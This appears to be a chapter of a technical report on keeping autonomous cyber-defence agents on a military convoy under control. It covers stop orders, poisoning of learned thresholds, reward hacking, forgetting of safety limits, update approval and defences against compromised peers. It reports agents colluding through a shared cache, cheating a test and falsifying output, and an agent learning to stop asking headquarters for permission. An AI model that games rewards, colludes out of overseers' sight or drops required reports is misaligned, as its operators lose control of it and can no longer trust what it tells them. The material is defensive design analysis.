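A stop command should not depend on the agent's cooperation, because a compromised agent could ignore it. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a test aircraft on which a separate component hands control from the neural network to the safety pilot when the pilot asks or the aircraft breaks a safety limit. The crew can also switch off the runtime monitor or change its settings, which is convenient in a flight test. On an uncrewed convoy, such access would give malware another target, so engineers should disable it before departure.

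A stop order needs a valid signature. It also needs the vehicle's name, a serial number and an expiry time, so that the enemy cannot reuse a genuine order. Resuming should be harder than stopping, because a false resume order could restart a compromised agent.

The authority also has to decide how many people must sign a stop order. Assume that three officers hold keys, that the enemy has a 1% chance of stealing each key during the mission, and that each officer is available 90% of the time, all independently. If one signature is enough, the enemy has about a 3% chance of being able to forge a stop order, and a genuine order fails for lack of an officer 0.1% of the time. If two are needed, that chance falls to about 0.03%, but genuine orders fail 2.8% of the time. The authority might therefore require one signature to stop a single vehicle and two to stop all seven.

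A vehicle out of contact needs other triggers for fail-safe mode. The rules for the supply mission might be:

| Trigger | Check before entry | Effect | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order from headquarters | Signature, vehicle, serial number and expiry time | The agent finishes or reverses its current action, then only observes | Signed order from two officers |
| Agent's software differs from the approved version | Comparison by the vehicle's own hardware | The agent loses its keys and stops | One restart from a protected copy, then inspection |
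| Monitor blocks three commands within an hour | The monitor's own count | The agent may take only reversible actions | Automatic after 24 hours, at most twice |
| Agent reports that it can no longer do its job | None | The agent may take only reversible actions | Signed order from headquarters |

The agent can enter the last of these modes without permission, because requiring it could keep a failing agent running. Kott also allows an agent to destroy itself when nothing else is possible. That may protect its secrets after a capture, but it leaves the vehicle undefended. If malware could trigger self-destruction with false evidence, it could remove the agent without having to defeat it.

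An attacker may be similarly tempted to trigger any fail-safe mode. Malware can trigger the third rule in the table just by provoking the agent into three forbidden commands. The rule therefore still lets the agent take reversible actions, as an expired permission does.

The vehicle also needs a safe place to stop when something fails. The F-16 filter relies on a backup manoeuvre that the aircraft can continue without breaking its limits. A supply vehicle that brakes to a halt may be safe in camp, but on an exposed road it may have stopped where the enemy wanted it. The authority could mark acceptable stopping places along the route before departure and let the vehicle drive slowly to the nearest one if its steering and brakes still work.

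## Controlling what the agent learns

An agent that learns keeps changing, even if the limits on its actions stay fixed for a whole mission. It may find a way around a limit or lose a skill that the tests relied on. The authority therefore has to decide what the agent may learn from, when a lesson may change its behaviour and who checks the lesson first.

### Three choices

Kott and colleagues leave three choices open for learning during a mission.

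| Choice | Performance | Exposure to attack | Earlier test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | Declines if the enemy changes methods | False data cannot change the agent, but an attack that works once will probably keep working on all seven vehicles | Remain valid within the tested conditions |
| Learning that only records | The same during the mission, but the next version may be better | False data can reach the next version through the records | Remain valid until someone installs a new version |
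| Learning that changes behaviour at once | May improve within hours | False data can change the agent during the mission | Become less applicable with every lesson |

With the third choice, good results from one agent also become weaker evidence about the others. If seven copies of a tested agent leave camp and each learns from what its own vehicle encounters, headquarters has seven different agents after a month.

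An authority that chooses "no learning" has to freeze the agent's memory as well as its model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a language-model agent write notes summarising its experience of ordinary programming tasks over three rounds. The model did not change, but the agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the notes and 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and not as rules raised refusals only to 66.9%. The experiment shows that harmless-looking notes can weaken a restriction that nobody meant to change, although it tested refusal of harmful requests and not obedience to rules of engagement.

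Recording suits the supply convoy best. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott (2019), in *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense*, suggest that agents store compressed records of attacks and responses, then upload them when they reach a place with better communications. The agent can still do limited learning of malware patterns, as long as an untested pattern can only trigger closer inspection.

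### Poisoning

Poisoning means corrupting the agent's behaviour by feeding it false data to learn from. The software stays exactly as approved, so attestation reveals nothing. Suppose that the agent learns how much radio traffic is normal by updating an estimate once a day:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × today's traffic

The agent raises an alarm when traffic exceeds 1.5 times its estimate of normal traffic. Malware that holds traffic at 1.4 times the estimate never sets off the alarm, but it pushes the estimate up by 4% a day. By day 30 the estimate has roughly tripled (1.04²⁹ ≈ 3.1), and the agent accepts more than four times the original traffic as normal.

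A learned value that keeps moving in one direction is a warning sign. The change may have a harmless cause, such as a busier radio network, so the agent cannot tell on its own whether the drift is a problem. The authority can cap the value at, say, 1.3 times its level at departure and require approval for anything higher.

Headquarters can also look for poisoning in the records. Kott and colleagues suggest checking an agent's observations against other sources, because the enemy may have staged them. If each lesson is stored with its source, engineers can also retrain the agent several times, leaving out a different source each time. If the agent detects much more malware without one computer's data, that computer deserves close inspection.

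### Forgetting

A neural network stores many skills in the same set of numbers, so training on a new task can overwrite an old one. Researchers have known about this problem, catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s. One remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), dates from 2017. It adds a penalty during training for changing the numbers that mattered most to earlier tasks:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

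Here θᵢ* is a parameter's value after the earlier training, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ measures how much the earlier task depended on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A high λ protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

An agent that remembers a skill may still forget a safety limit. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of memory on simulated robots. One robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored its legs. PPO, an ordinary learning method, had a violation score of 7,368 and a forgetting score of 0.242. CPO, which is designed to respect limits, lowered the violation score to 496 but forgot far more, scoring 0.588. The researchers' Safe EWC, which combines the EWC penalty with a penalty for violations,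 scored lower than both on each measure, at 393 and 0.180.

Safe EWC did much worse when a robot arm had to do household tasks without tipping over a coffee mug, completing 14% of them, compared with 85% for CPO. But CPO broke the safety limit more often when the task changed, and again when the same task came up a second time, although the limit stayed the same throughout.

These tests were easier than a military mission in two respects. The researchers told the agents when the task had changed, but an enemy will not announce a new method. They also accepted occasional safety violations as long as the average stayed low, whereas deleting the steering software once is enough to strand a vehicle. Limits on such actions therefore belong in a runtime monitor that learning cannot alter.

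Regularly testing the agent against a stored set of old attacks in an isolated environment can reveal forgetting. If it used to defeat 95% of them, it should fail to defeat about two or three out of 50. Ten failures would be a strong sign that it has lost a skill.

### Rewards met in unintended ways

An agent that learns from rewards may find a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Kott and colleagues describe a deliberately crude scoring method in which experts assign each observation a number for the strength of enemy activity. The agent adds up the numbers, and a higher total means a worse score. Kott and colleagues say the method would not really work. One reason is that an agent that stops looking observes no enemy activity and gets a perfect score.

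Their two sample episodes have a similar problem. In one, the agent deletes an unexpected file but still sees enemy traffic, and the episode's value is −0.09. In the other, it plants a fake password file and later receives an alert, and the value is −0.57. An agent that learned from these values would delete files and stop setting traps, even though the alert may have meant that the trap had detected an intruder.

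Shao and colleagues found the same kind of failure in language-model agents. They gave seven models a memory of past actions and feedback in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the organisation. Without the memory, none did. In a separate simulation of customer service, an agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its behaviour had collapsed, because it had learned to link refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues tested the agent with only ten questions at a time, so the result shows that one event can cause such a collapse, but not how often this happens.

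An enemy could deliberately arrange an event like the customer-service agent's, which happened without an attack. For example, malware might become inactive whenever the agent restarts the navigation computer, until the agent wrongly learns that restarts defeat malware. The malware could then disable navigation by becoming active again, which would prompt the agent to restart the computer.

A rising score is suspicious if independent measures do not improve with it. For the convoy, these could include hours of working navigation and the amount of malware technicians find after the mission. Kott and colleagues discuss letting the agent learn its own scoring rule, but warn that this flexibility may be unsuitable for some uses. An authority that relies on tests should keep the rule fixed during the mission, since changing it can change every later decision.

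### A sound lesson that breaks the chain of command

An agent can also learn something that is true but unacceptable. De Lucia and colleagues warn that an agent might learn that requests to headquarters are generally fruitless and stop making them. Blue-17 could learn only one thing from its 28-second episode, that asking wastes ten seconds.

Suppose the agent gains 10 units from a reply and loses 1 by waiting for it. Asking is worthwhile as long as the chance of a reply is at least 10%. If the agent starts with no evidence about that chance, a standard estimate of it after n unanswered requests is 1/(n + 2). After nine failures the estimate is 1/11, or about 9%, and the agent stops asking. If the jamming ends the next day, the agent will not find out, because it no longer sends the requests that would correct its estimate.

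The mistake here is to treat a duty as an option to be judged by its results; the data is not poisoned and the arithmetic is right. An officer who gets no answer for a week still has to report, and to ask permission where orders require it. The specification therefore needs a list of duties that learning cannot change, alongside the list of forbidden actions. A separate program can send each required request and enforce the waiting time. The agent may still learn which reversible steps are most useful while it waits.

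A fall in requests per incident would reveal this failure, but only if someone counts the incidents independently. Engineers should also look for related lessons. An agent might learn that detailed reports lead to tighter restrictions, or that the monitor blocks "delete" but allows "rename".

### Admitting an update

An update should reach the vehicles only after people have had a chance to find these failures. Suppose that the convoy uploads its records on day 10 and headquarters trains a new version from them. The procedure could be:

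1. **Isolate it.** Train and run the candidate on separate computers, with no access to the approved version, the test answers or any operational keys.
2. **Run fixed tests.** Use the same old attacks, duties and forbidden actions for every version, plus some new attacks that the developers have not seen. A single forbidden action means rejection, however much the average has improved.
3. **Compare it with the approved baseline.** Run both versions under the same conditions, and examine each important skill separately.
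4. **Sign it.** Sign the exact package that passed, and add its measurements to the approved values.
5. **Release it to a few agents.** Start with one vehicle, preferably one that can stop without blocking the others.
6. **Keep a way back.** Store the previous version and a copy of its memory where the new version cannot alter them.

The comparison in step 3 takes more runs than a developer might expect. Suppose that the approved version defeats 95% of attacks and headquarters wants to detect a fall to 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of rejecting an equally good update and wants an 80% chance of catching the fall. The number of runs for each version is:

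n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 340

The values 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard normal values for a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% would take about 6,400 runs per version.

Even with 340 runs, the test misses a five-point fall 20% of the time. If developers submit three updates that each cause such a fall, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Detecting the fall 95% of the time takes about 595 runs per version and reduces that chance to 14%.

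Headquarters could instead reject every update unless the results show, with 95% confidence, that it is less than five points worse than the old version. An update that is five points worse would then pass only about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of three such updates passes would again be 14%. This takes about 235 runs per version if headquarters is willing to reject 20% of updates that are as good as the old version. This approach is usually worthwhile for a mission where the old version still works.

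The trial on one vehicle cannot replace these runs. At two attacks per vehicle per month, the vehicle will face an average of 0.2 attacks in three days, so the trial will hardly ever reveal a drop in detection. It may reveal crashes, excessive processor use or needless entries into fail-safe mode.

Reverting to the previous version can also conflict with the rule that version numbers only increase. The authority can avoid this by re-signing the previous version, before the trial starts, with a higher number than the new version's. Reverting will not recover files that the new version deleted, so the new version should have permission only for reversible actions during the trial.

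### Small losses that add up

Suppose five updates each lower an agent's success rate by one percentage point, together taking it from 95% to 90%, and headquarters compares each update only with the version before it. With 340 fresh runs per version, each comparison has only a 12% to 14% chance of detecting the drop, so there is roughly an even chance that all five updates pass. Comparing the fifth update directly with the original would detect the full drop 80% of the time.

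Medical statisticians use the term "bio-creep" for a gradual decline in performance over a series of approved updates. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for a program that diagnoses a condition, measuring the share of ill people the program identified and the share of healthy people it cleared. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 percentage points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each update only with the latest approved version consistently let both measures decline. Policies that compared each update with every earlier approved version, and limited the total risk of wrong approvals, kept the decline under control.

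Comparing an update only with the original, by contrast, can let it undo earlier gains. If earlier updates raised the convoy agent from 95% to 98%, a new one that returned it to 95% would still pass. In another of Feng and colleagues' simulations, where the proposed updates alternately improved and declined, this policy performed worst. Headquarters should therefore keep the original and every later approved version for comparison.

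The guarantees in this work assume the data come from the same source throughout, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that they no longer hold when conditions change. Military agents are often updated because the enemy has changed methods. Headquarters can report results on old and new attacks separately, so a gain on one does not hide a loss on the other. It also needs fresh test cases, because developers who see the results of the same test many times will gradually fit the agent to it.

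### Learning from other agents

Federated learning lets agents share what they learn without exchanging their data. A central server sends every agent the same model, each agent trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server combines these changes into a new shared model. The simplest version averages them.

One compromised agent can ruin an average. Suppose that six sound agents suggest changing one of the model's numbers by 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, while the compromised seventh sends −50. The average is about −6.3. Several aggregation rules try to withstand this:

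- The median takes the middle value, here 0.9.
- The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, which gives 0.94.
- Krum selects the contribution closest to its nearest neighbours, here 0.9 or 1.1.
- Bulyan uses Krum to choose several contributions and then applies a form of trimmed mean to them.
- FLTrust compares each contribution with what the server learns from a small, trusted data set of its own.

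With seven agents, Krum's usual guarantee holds for at most two compromised agents, and Bulyan's for at most one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation for Real-Time Threat Intelligence* (2026) reports that rules such as the median can tolerate up to 50% compromised participants under certain kinds of attack.

A careful attacker can do damage within these guarantees. The six sound agents alone have a median of 1.0, so the compromised one has already moved the result by 0.1. It could push in the same direction every round. *XFED* (2026) describes an existing attack, PoisonedFL, that does this using only the shared model the server sends to everyone. The attacker can also make small changes to many of the model's numbers, as *SpectralKrum* (2025) explains. Shifting a million numbers by 0.1 each looks minor for any one number, but it moves the model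 a total distance of 0.1 × √1,000,000 = 100.

Recent attacks have defeated several published defences. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), attackers who controlled 10% of the members cut the accuracy of a model protected by a defence called MUD-HoG from 91% to 67% on handwritten digits. On a harder set of photographs in ten categories, accuracy fell from 70% to 10%, which is no better than guessing. When attackers controlled more than 30% of the members, all three defences in the study failed to detect the attack. In *FedIDM* (2026), Bulyan, the trimmed mean and a version of Krum also failed when attackers controlled a substantial share of the members. These experiments used images, so the figures may not carry over to malware. But in a convoy of seven, one compromised vehicle is 14% of the members and three are 43%, which are above the 10% and 30% levels in the first study.

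The defences also work less well when members have different data. *ProDiGy* (2025) tested groups of ten with three attackers and found that colluding attackers could then manipulate many of the rules. Its own method held up better but still lost accuracy. If only the fourth vehicle in the convoy has met a new kind of malware, its contribution will differ from those of the other six, and a rule that removes outliers may discard what it learned.

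Another approach is attestation, which lets the server check how an agent produced its contribution, not only whether the contribution looks unusual. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) reports that its system, Sentinel, reduced the success rate of targeted attacks to zero in every test. In one test with unevenly distributed pictures of clothing, the alternatives let between 18% and 99.5% of such attacks succeed. However, malware on a vehicle can stage events for an agent to observe, and the agent may then learn something false even though its approved software is running as intended.

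The convoy should therefore share evidence and leave the learning to headquarters. Each vehicle can upload the suspicious program, the agent's actions and the outcome, and engineers can try to reproduce the attack before they train on it. They can then consider a lesson from an attack that only one of the seven vehicles has encountered. A malware sample of a few megabytes is also easier to send over a poor link than changes to a 4-gigabyte model.

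## Letting agents cooperate when one may be compromised

Even if headquarters does the learning, agents may still need one another during the mission. Kott and colleagues want every agent to be able to deal with a problem alone, and to cooperate only to extend what it can see, plan or do. An agent built this way can ignore a doubtful message, which makes cooperation much safer, but it still needs some way to tell which messages are doubtful.

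### From first contact to joint action

Suppose the second and fifth supply vehicles meet on day 12 after three days out of range of each other. Agent 2, on the second vehicle, has noticed strange traffic from the program that distributes map updates. The fifth vehicle runs the same program.

The agents must first find each other. In the design by Kott and colleagues, an agent can choose not to be discoverable when the risk is high, and headquarters can hide all the agents during a severe attack. Once agents 2 and 5 have found each other, agent 5 gives its name, and agent 2 sends it a fresh random number to sign, as in attestation. A valid signature shows that the sender can use agent 5's key, but malware controlling agent 5 could use it too. If the signature is invalid, agent 2 should discard the message and ask again.

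Next, the agents tell each other which services they run and how much memory, storage and processing capacity they have. This helps an overloaded agent find another that can take over a task, but it also gives a compromised agent a description of every vehicle it meets. Kott and colleagues therefore want agents to share only what the joint task requires. The authority could load the list of services before departure, so the agents would only have to tell each other how much spare capacity they have.

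Agent 2 now sends its warning to agent 5. In a similar example, Kott and colleagues give the receiving agent four options: stop the program at once, stop it after finishing its current plan, stop it only if the other agent takes over one of its tasks, or ignore the warning. If agent 2 is compromised, the fifth vehicle loses its map updates under the first option, and the third also gives the enemy one of agent 5's tasks.

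Agent 5 would do better to check agent 2's warning for itself. Agent 2 can send the hash of the suspicious file and the network address that the program contacted, and agent 5 can look for both on its own vehicle. If it finds them, it acts on its own evidence and under its own rules of engagement. If it finds neither, it can watch the program more closely for a day, so a false warning uses only some processor time.

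Other actions need a joint decision, such as changing the radio settings on all the vehicles at the same time. An agent can accept a proposal, reject it or make another, and once the agents agree, they record the terms and update their plans. Kott and colleagues leave the details of negotiation to later work. The record should at least show who proposed the action, on what evidence, and when the agreement expires. If a member turns out to be compromised, the agents could then trace everything they did at its request and reverse what they can.

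Copying an agent onto another agent's computer needs the strictest rule. In the 28-second episode, software on Blue-23's device accepted the new copy because Blue-17 had authenticated itself, so a hijacked Blue-17 could have replaced an uncompromised Blue-23 in the same way. De Lucia and colleagues suggest requiring a certain number of nodes to approve before an agent can move to a new device. If at most two agents are compromised, three approvals include at least one from an uncompromised agent, provided that each approval comes from a different agent.

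### False members

In a Sybil attack, an enemy joins a group under many invented names. Suppose the convoy decides by majority vote and the enemy controls one of its seven agents. If the enemy can add six false members, it has seven of the 13 votes and wins every time. Authenticating each message does not help if the group has given every false member a valid key.

The convoy can prevent this by fixing its membership before departure. Each agent carries a list of seven names and their public keys, and only an order signed by headquarters can change the list. This is a reasonable restriction for a 30-day mission with a known set of vehicles.

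A fixed list is less practical when other units may join the force along the way. In that case, the authority can issue each newcomer a certificate tied to its security chip, so that nobody can use one chip to enrol ten members. De Lucia and colleagues envisage a new device getting the software it needs to join from a device already in the network. The newcomer should check the authority's signature on that software, because the device supplying it may be compromised.

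Neither method stops an enemy who has copied a genuine member's key. The other agents may notice if the same name is used to report positions 40 kilometres apart within a minute, but an enemy can avoid this by silencing the real agent first.

### Sharing keys among many agents

Two agents that have never met need a key in common before they can authenticate each other. For small devices with little computing power, Kott and colleagues suggest random key pre-distribution, which Eschenauer and Gligor proposed in 2002. The authority creates a large pool of S keys and gives each device m of them at random. When two devices meet, they look for a key that both hold. The probability that they find at least one is:

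p = 1 − C(S − m, m) / C(S, m)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all m keys of the second device come from the S − m keys that the first does not hold. If each device holds 83 of 10,000 keys, p is about 0.50. Two devices that share no key can set one up through a third device, but the third can then read that key.

Capturing one device gives the enemy 83 keys, or 0.83% of the pool. If each link uses a single key, the enemy then has a 0.83% chance of being able to read any given link between two other devices. After 50 captures, that chance is about 34%. Giving each device 150 keys would let about 90% of pairs connect directly, but each capture would reveal 1.5% of the pool.

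The captured keys also help the enemy impersonate other devices. In a network of 1,000 devices, about eight hold any given key, so a message protected with that key does not show which of them sent it. The enemy could use the 83 keys under a series of invented names. Designers can make this harder by deriving each device's keys from its name. An invented name would then require 83 particular keys, and an enemy who had captured one device would on average hold fewer than one of them.

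The authority can give each pair of the seven supply vehicles its own key, so they do not need random pre-distribution. This takes 21 keys in total, with six stored on each vehicle, and capturing a vehicle exposes only its six links. Random pre-distribution becomes attractive with thousands of sensors, since a separate key for every pair among 10,000 devices would require each device to store 9,999 keys.

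### Agreement when some agents lie

Even with a fixed membership and sound keys, a compromised member can tell different agents different things. In a group of three, for example, agent 1 might order agent 2 to change the radio channel, while agent 3 reports that agent 1 told it to stay on the old one. Agent 2 cannot tell whether agent 1 gave contradictory orders or agent 3 is lying about the order it received.

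Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved in 1980 that this problem has no solution for three agents if one may lie and the messages are unsigned. In general, n agents can be sure of reaching agreement despite f liars only if:

n ≥ 3f + 1

Seven agents therefore tolerate two liars, while six tolerate only one. The classic method for unsigned messages also needs a lot of traffic for agents that are trying to stay hidden. Agent 1 sends its order to the other six, each of them repeats it to five others, and each of those repeats what it heard to four more, so one order takes 6 + 30 + 120 = 156 messages.

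If agents sign their messages, agent 3 can no longer change agent 1's order when passing it on, and two contradictory orders with agent 1's signature prove that agent 1 is at fault. If messages also always arrive within a known time, the sound agents can agree on what agent 1 ordered, no matter how many of the others lie. A vote on what the agents have observed still needs a majority of sound agents, so a group of seven could tolerate at most three liars.

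Jamming removes much of this advantage, because an agent cannot tell a silent liar from a sound agent that is out of contact. When messages may take any length of time, seven agents can again tolerate only two liars, even with signatures. The group cannot wait for more than five votes, since two liars may never reply. Any two sets of five votes out of seven have at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 voters in common, and at least one of these must be sound. A sound agent does not vote for two conflicting plans, so the group cannot adopt both. With six agents, the group could wait for at most four votes, and two sets of four may have only the two liars in common, who could vote for both plans.

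Vehicles out of contact count against the same limit. If three of the seven are behind a mountain, the remaining four cannot collect five votes, even if none of the seven is compromised. The authority therefore has to specify what each agent does when no decision arrives. For example, the agent might keep its current radio settings and try again after an hour.

Agreement means only that the sound agents reach the same conclusion. If agent 1 is sound but mistakes the map program for malware, the procedure ensures that all the sound agents receive the same mistaken report. Malware that plants the same false evidence on every vehicle could even produce a unanimous vote for the wrong action.

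### Pooling judgements

Voting can improve accuracy if the agents make different mistakes. If seven agents each judge correctly 80% of the time whether a program is malicious, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. If two of the seven are compromised and always vote for the wrong answer, at least four of the five sound agents must be right, and the figure drops to 74%, which is worse than a single sound agent would do alone. Even when no agent is compromised, 97% is optimistic for agents that run the same software, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

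Cooperating agents can give some votes more weight than others. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks autonomous vehicles by how well each can see the scene, for example to tell whether a pedestrian is on a crossing. Under the paper's two-expert rule, a vehicle changes its judgement only if the two vehicles ranked just above it both disagree with it.

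They tested the two-expert rule on 20 synthetic systems in 100 random configurations, in which 52.7% of the initial judgements were wrong. The rule corrected nearly all of these errors and introduced few new ones. Majority voting introduced far more errors than it corrected, as would be expected when more than half of the initial judgements were wrong. In a group whose members had error rates of 0 to 22%, majority voting did better than the two-expert rule. In a group with error rates of 80 to 95%, every rule did more harm than good on average.

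The ranking in these simulations was correct by design and the errors were random, but an enemy would try to compromise the agents at the top. Suppose the second-ranked agent lies and the third makes an honest mistake that matches the lie. The fourth agent then sees two experts who disagree with it and adopts their wrong answer. Every agent below it does the same, even though the first-ranked agent was right.

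A ranking of agents may still be useful to the convoy if the authority sets it, since a compromised agent would rate itself highly. The agent on the vehicle running the suspicious program could rank first for questions about that program because it has the most direct evidence. But the malware is also most likely to have reached that agent, so its report alone should not be enough for an irreversible action.

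### Reputation

Agents can also judge one another by their records. Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016), in *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy in Big Data*, describe models in which the score is the expected probability that an agent will keep its commitments, given how often it has done so before. If every probability is equally likely at the start, the score is:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

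An agent with no record scores 0.5, and so does an agent with 50 good reports and 50 bad ones, although the first is unknown and the second is known to be unreliable. Some of the models that Abbass and colleagues review distinguish these cases, for example by recording uncertainty separately. The convoy's agents could store the number of reports next to the score.

The rule reacts slowly when a reliable agent starts sending false reports. Suppose agent 5 sends 40 good reports, then the enemy takes it over and uses it to send five false ones. Its score is still 41/47, or 0.87. If the other agents heed warnings from any agent that scores at least 0.8, agent 5's score does not fall below the threshold until its tenth false report.

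Discounting gives recent reports more weight. Before adding each new report, the agent multiplies both totals by a factor such as 0.9. After the same 40 good reports and five bad ones, the good total is about 5.8 and the bad total about 4.1, so the score is 0.57. Agent 5's score now falls below 0.8 at its second false report.

| Discount factor | Score after 40 good reports | After one bad report | After five bad reports |
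|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

Faster discounting also lowers the scores of sound agents. With a factor of 0.5, an agent that has never been wrong can't score above 0.75, and one honest mistake reduces its score to that of an agent with no history. Faster discounting also helps an enemy, because its false reports soon lose their weight. At that factor, four true reports after five false ones bring the score back above 0.7. Even with a factor of 0.9, an enemy can send one false report in every twelve indefinitely and keep its score at 0.8 or above.

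A patient enemy can defeat all these versions by reporting truthfully on trivial matters until it needs a lie to be believed. The formula treats reliability as a fixed probability, but the enemy decides when to lie. Separate scores for routine reports and serious warnings would prevent an agent from using routine reports to build trust in its serious warnings, but serious warnings are rare. If each vehicle is attacked twice in a month-long mission, an agent that correctly reports both attacks ends with a score of only 3/4 for serious warnings.

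Someone also has to judge whether each report was good. An agent can check some reports itself, but if it relies on ratings from others, compromised agents can rate one another highly and sound agents poorly. A discredited agent could also rejoin under a new name with a score of 0.5, unless the group's membership is fixed.

The convoy could therefore use reputation only to reduce an agent's influence. The other agents would ignore warnings from an agent with a low score until headquarters had investigated, but no agent could use a high score to trigger an action that the rules otherwise forbid.

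### Experiments with cooperating defenders

Experiments on cooperating cyber-defence agents have mostly tested whether uncompromised agents can work together at all. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues simulated a convoy in which an automated military truck follows a crewed one. An attacker hijacks a module on the leading truck's internal network and sends false position messages to divert the convoy.

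To defend the truck, one agent has to cut off the source of the false messages before another resets the navigation module. The reset is needed because the module rejects positions that are too far from its current estimate, so once the false messages have corrupted that estimate, it rejects the correct positions as well.

Cheah and colleagues trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 5 for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo. A pair of agents earned the full reward except when the attack came from one of the two GPS modules. In that case, the first agent cut off a distance sensor by mistake and the reward was zero, the same as for a vehicle that never arrives.

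The agents had learned little cooperation in the usual sense. The second agent reset the navigation module whatever it observed, and the first cut off the truck's media system even when nothing was wrong. Some agents had earlier learned to disable modules before any attack began, which Cheah and colleagues call "pre-blocking". This left the other agents with nothing to do, so they learned not to act. The researchers intend to add a reward for keeping systems available. Without one, a similar agent on a supply vehicle might protect navigation by repeatedly interrupting it.

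Agents that always train together can come to depend on each other's habits, so Cheah and colleagues trained each agent alongside many different versions of the others. This part of the training would be useful for the convoy, because it may help an agent cope when a partner is missing or has received an update.

The experiment provides little evidence about compromised partners. The attacker followed a script, a simulated detector raised the alarms, and Cheah and colleagues did not report a test in which one of the defending agents was hostile. They argue that spreading the defence over many nodes makes it more robust because an enemy would have to defeat more of them. That is plausible if the nodes can work alone, but a single hostile node might do a lot of damage if the others accept its messages. The agents also cooperated only within one truck, and the researchers left communication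 between vehicles for later work.

### Cooperation that nobody planned

Agents may also cooperate when their designers meant to keep them apart. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped investigate an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

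*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were taking a test of hacking skills in separate sandboxes but could all reach a shared software cache. One agent turned the cache into a message board, and more than 50 others had posted there within a few hours. They helped one another cheat on the test and divided up the work. Some deliberately ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. Over 7% of the transcripts contained command output falsified by an agent, although the examples the investigators saw were trial attempts that were easy to notice.

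These general-purpose agents could write programs and devise new methods. A cyber-defence agent that chooses from a fixed list of responses could not set up a message board, and seven vehicles with poor radio links offer far fewer opportunities for such cooperation than a data centre. How often it happens is also unknown, because the investigation covered only about a week of one incident. The incident is more relevant to network-defence agents built on language models, which may have similar abilities and better connections than the vehicles.

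The incident does show that agents are not isolated if one can write to something that another can read. For the supply vehicles, this could include the store of map updates, the maintenance equipment and the logs at headquarters. Before departure, engineers should list everything the agents share in this way and remove any access the mission does not need.

Shared software also exposes a weakness in the calculations about liars. Seven agents can tolerate two liars, but if all seven run the same software and it leads them to misbehave in the same way, no sound majority remains. The runtime monitor on each vehicle must therefore refuse a forbidden command however many agents have agreed to it. Headquarters should also review the agents' records together, because each agent's part in a joint plan may look harmless.

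Restricting the messages agents can send each other would help against both hostile members and unplanned cooperation. In the fourth CAGE Challenge, a public competition in simulated cyber defence, five defending agents guarded different parts of a network, and each could broadcast only eight bits at every step. Eight bits allow 256 messages, so testers can try every one on a receiving agent. The convoy could use a similarly small vocabulary for urgent warnings and send the supporting evidence separately in a fixed format. Agents that learn could still start using a permitted message in a way nobody intended, so testers would also have to check that each message keeps its approved meaning.

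## Keeping the agent trustworthy over a long deployment

The limits on what an agent does, learns and tells other agents have to hold on day 30 as well as on day 1. Most tests before deployment last hours or days, so they reveal little about faults that take weeks to develop.

Even an agent that never changes becomes more likely to cause harm the longer it runs. Suppose that an agent takes one harmful action per 100,000 hours on average. The seven supply vehicles accumulate 5,040 agent-hours in 30 days, so the probability of at least one harmful action is:

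1 − e^(−5,040/100,000) ≈ 4.9%

For a one-day mission the figure is 0.17%, and for twelve month-long missions it is 45%.

This calculation assumes a constant rate, which is optimistic. If the rate climbs steadily from 1 to 3 per 100,000 hours during the month, the probability roughly doubles to 9.6%. The last ten days then carry twice as much risk as the first ten, so a ten-day trial would make the agent look safer than it is.

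The rate may climb for several reasons. The convoy may enter an area with different radio traffic, or the enemy may change methods. Mud may clog a wheel sensor until it reads zero at low speed, and the program that checks the agent's commands would then let the agent delete files on a moving vehicle. Clocks also drift. An ordinary quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million is off by about 52 seconds after 30 days, so two vehicles' clocks could differ by about 104 seconds, and one vehicle might reject a valid stop order as expired. If the authority issues 30-day certificates five days before departure, they expire on day 25, and all seven agents can no longer prove their identity.

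### Detecting drift

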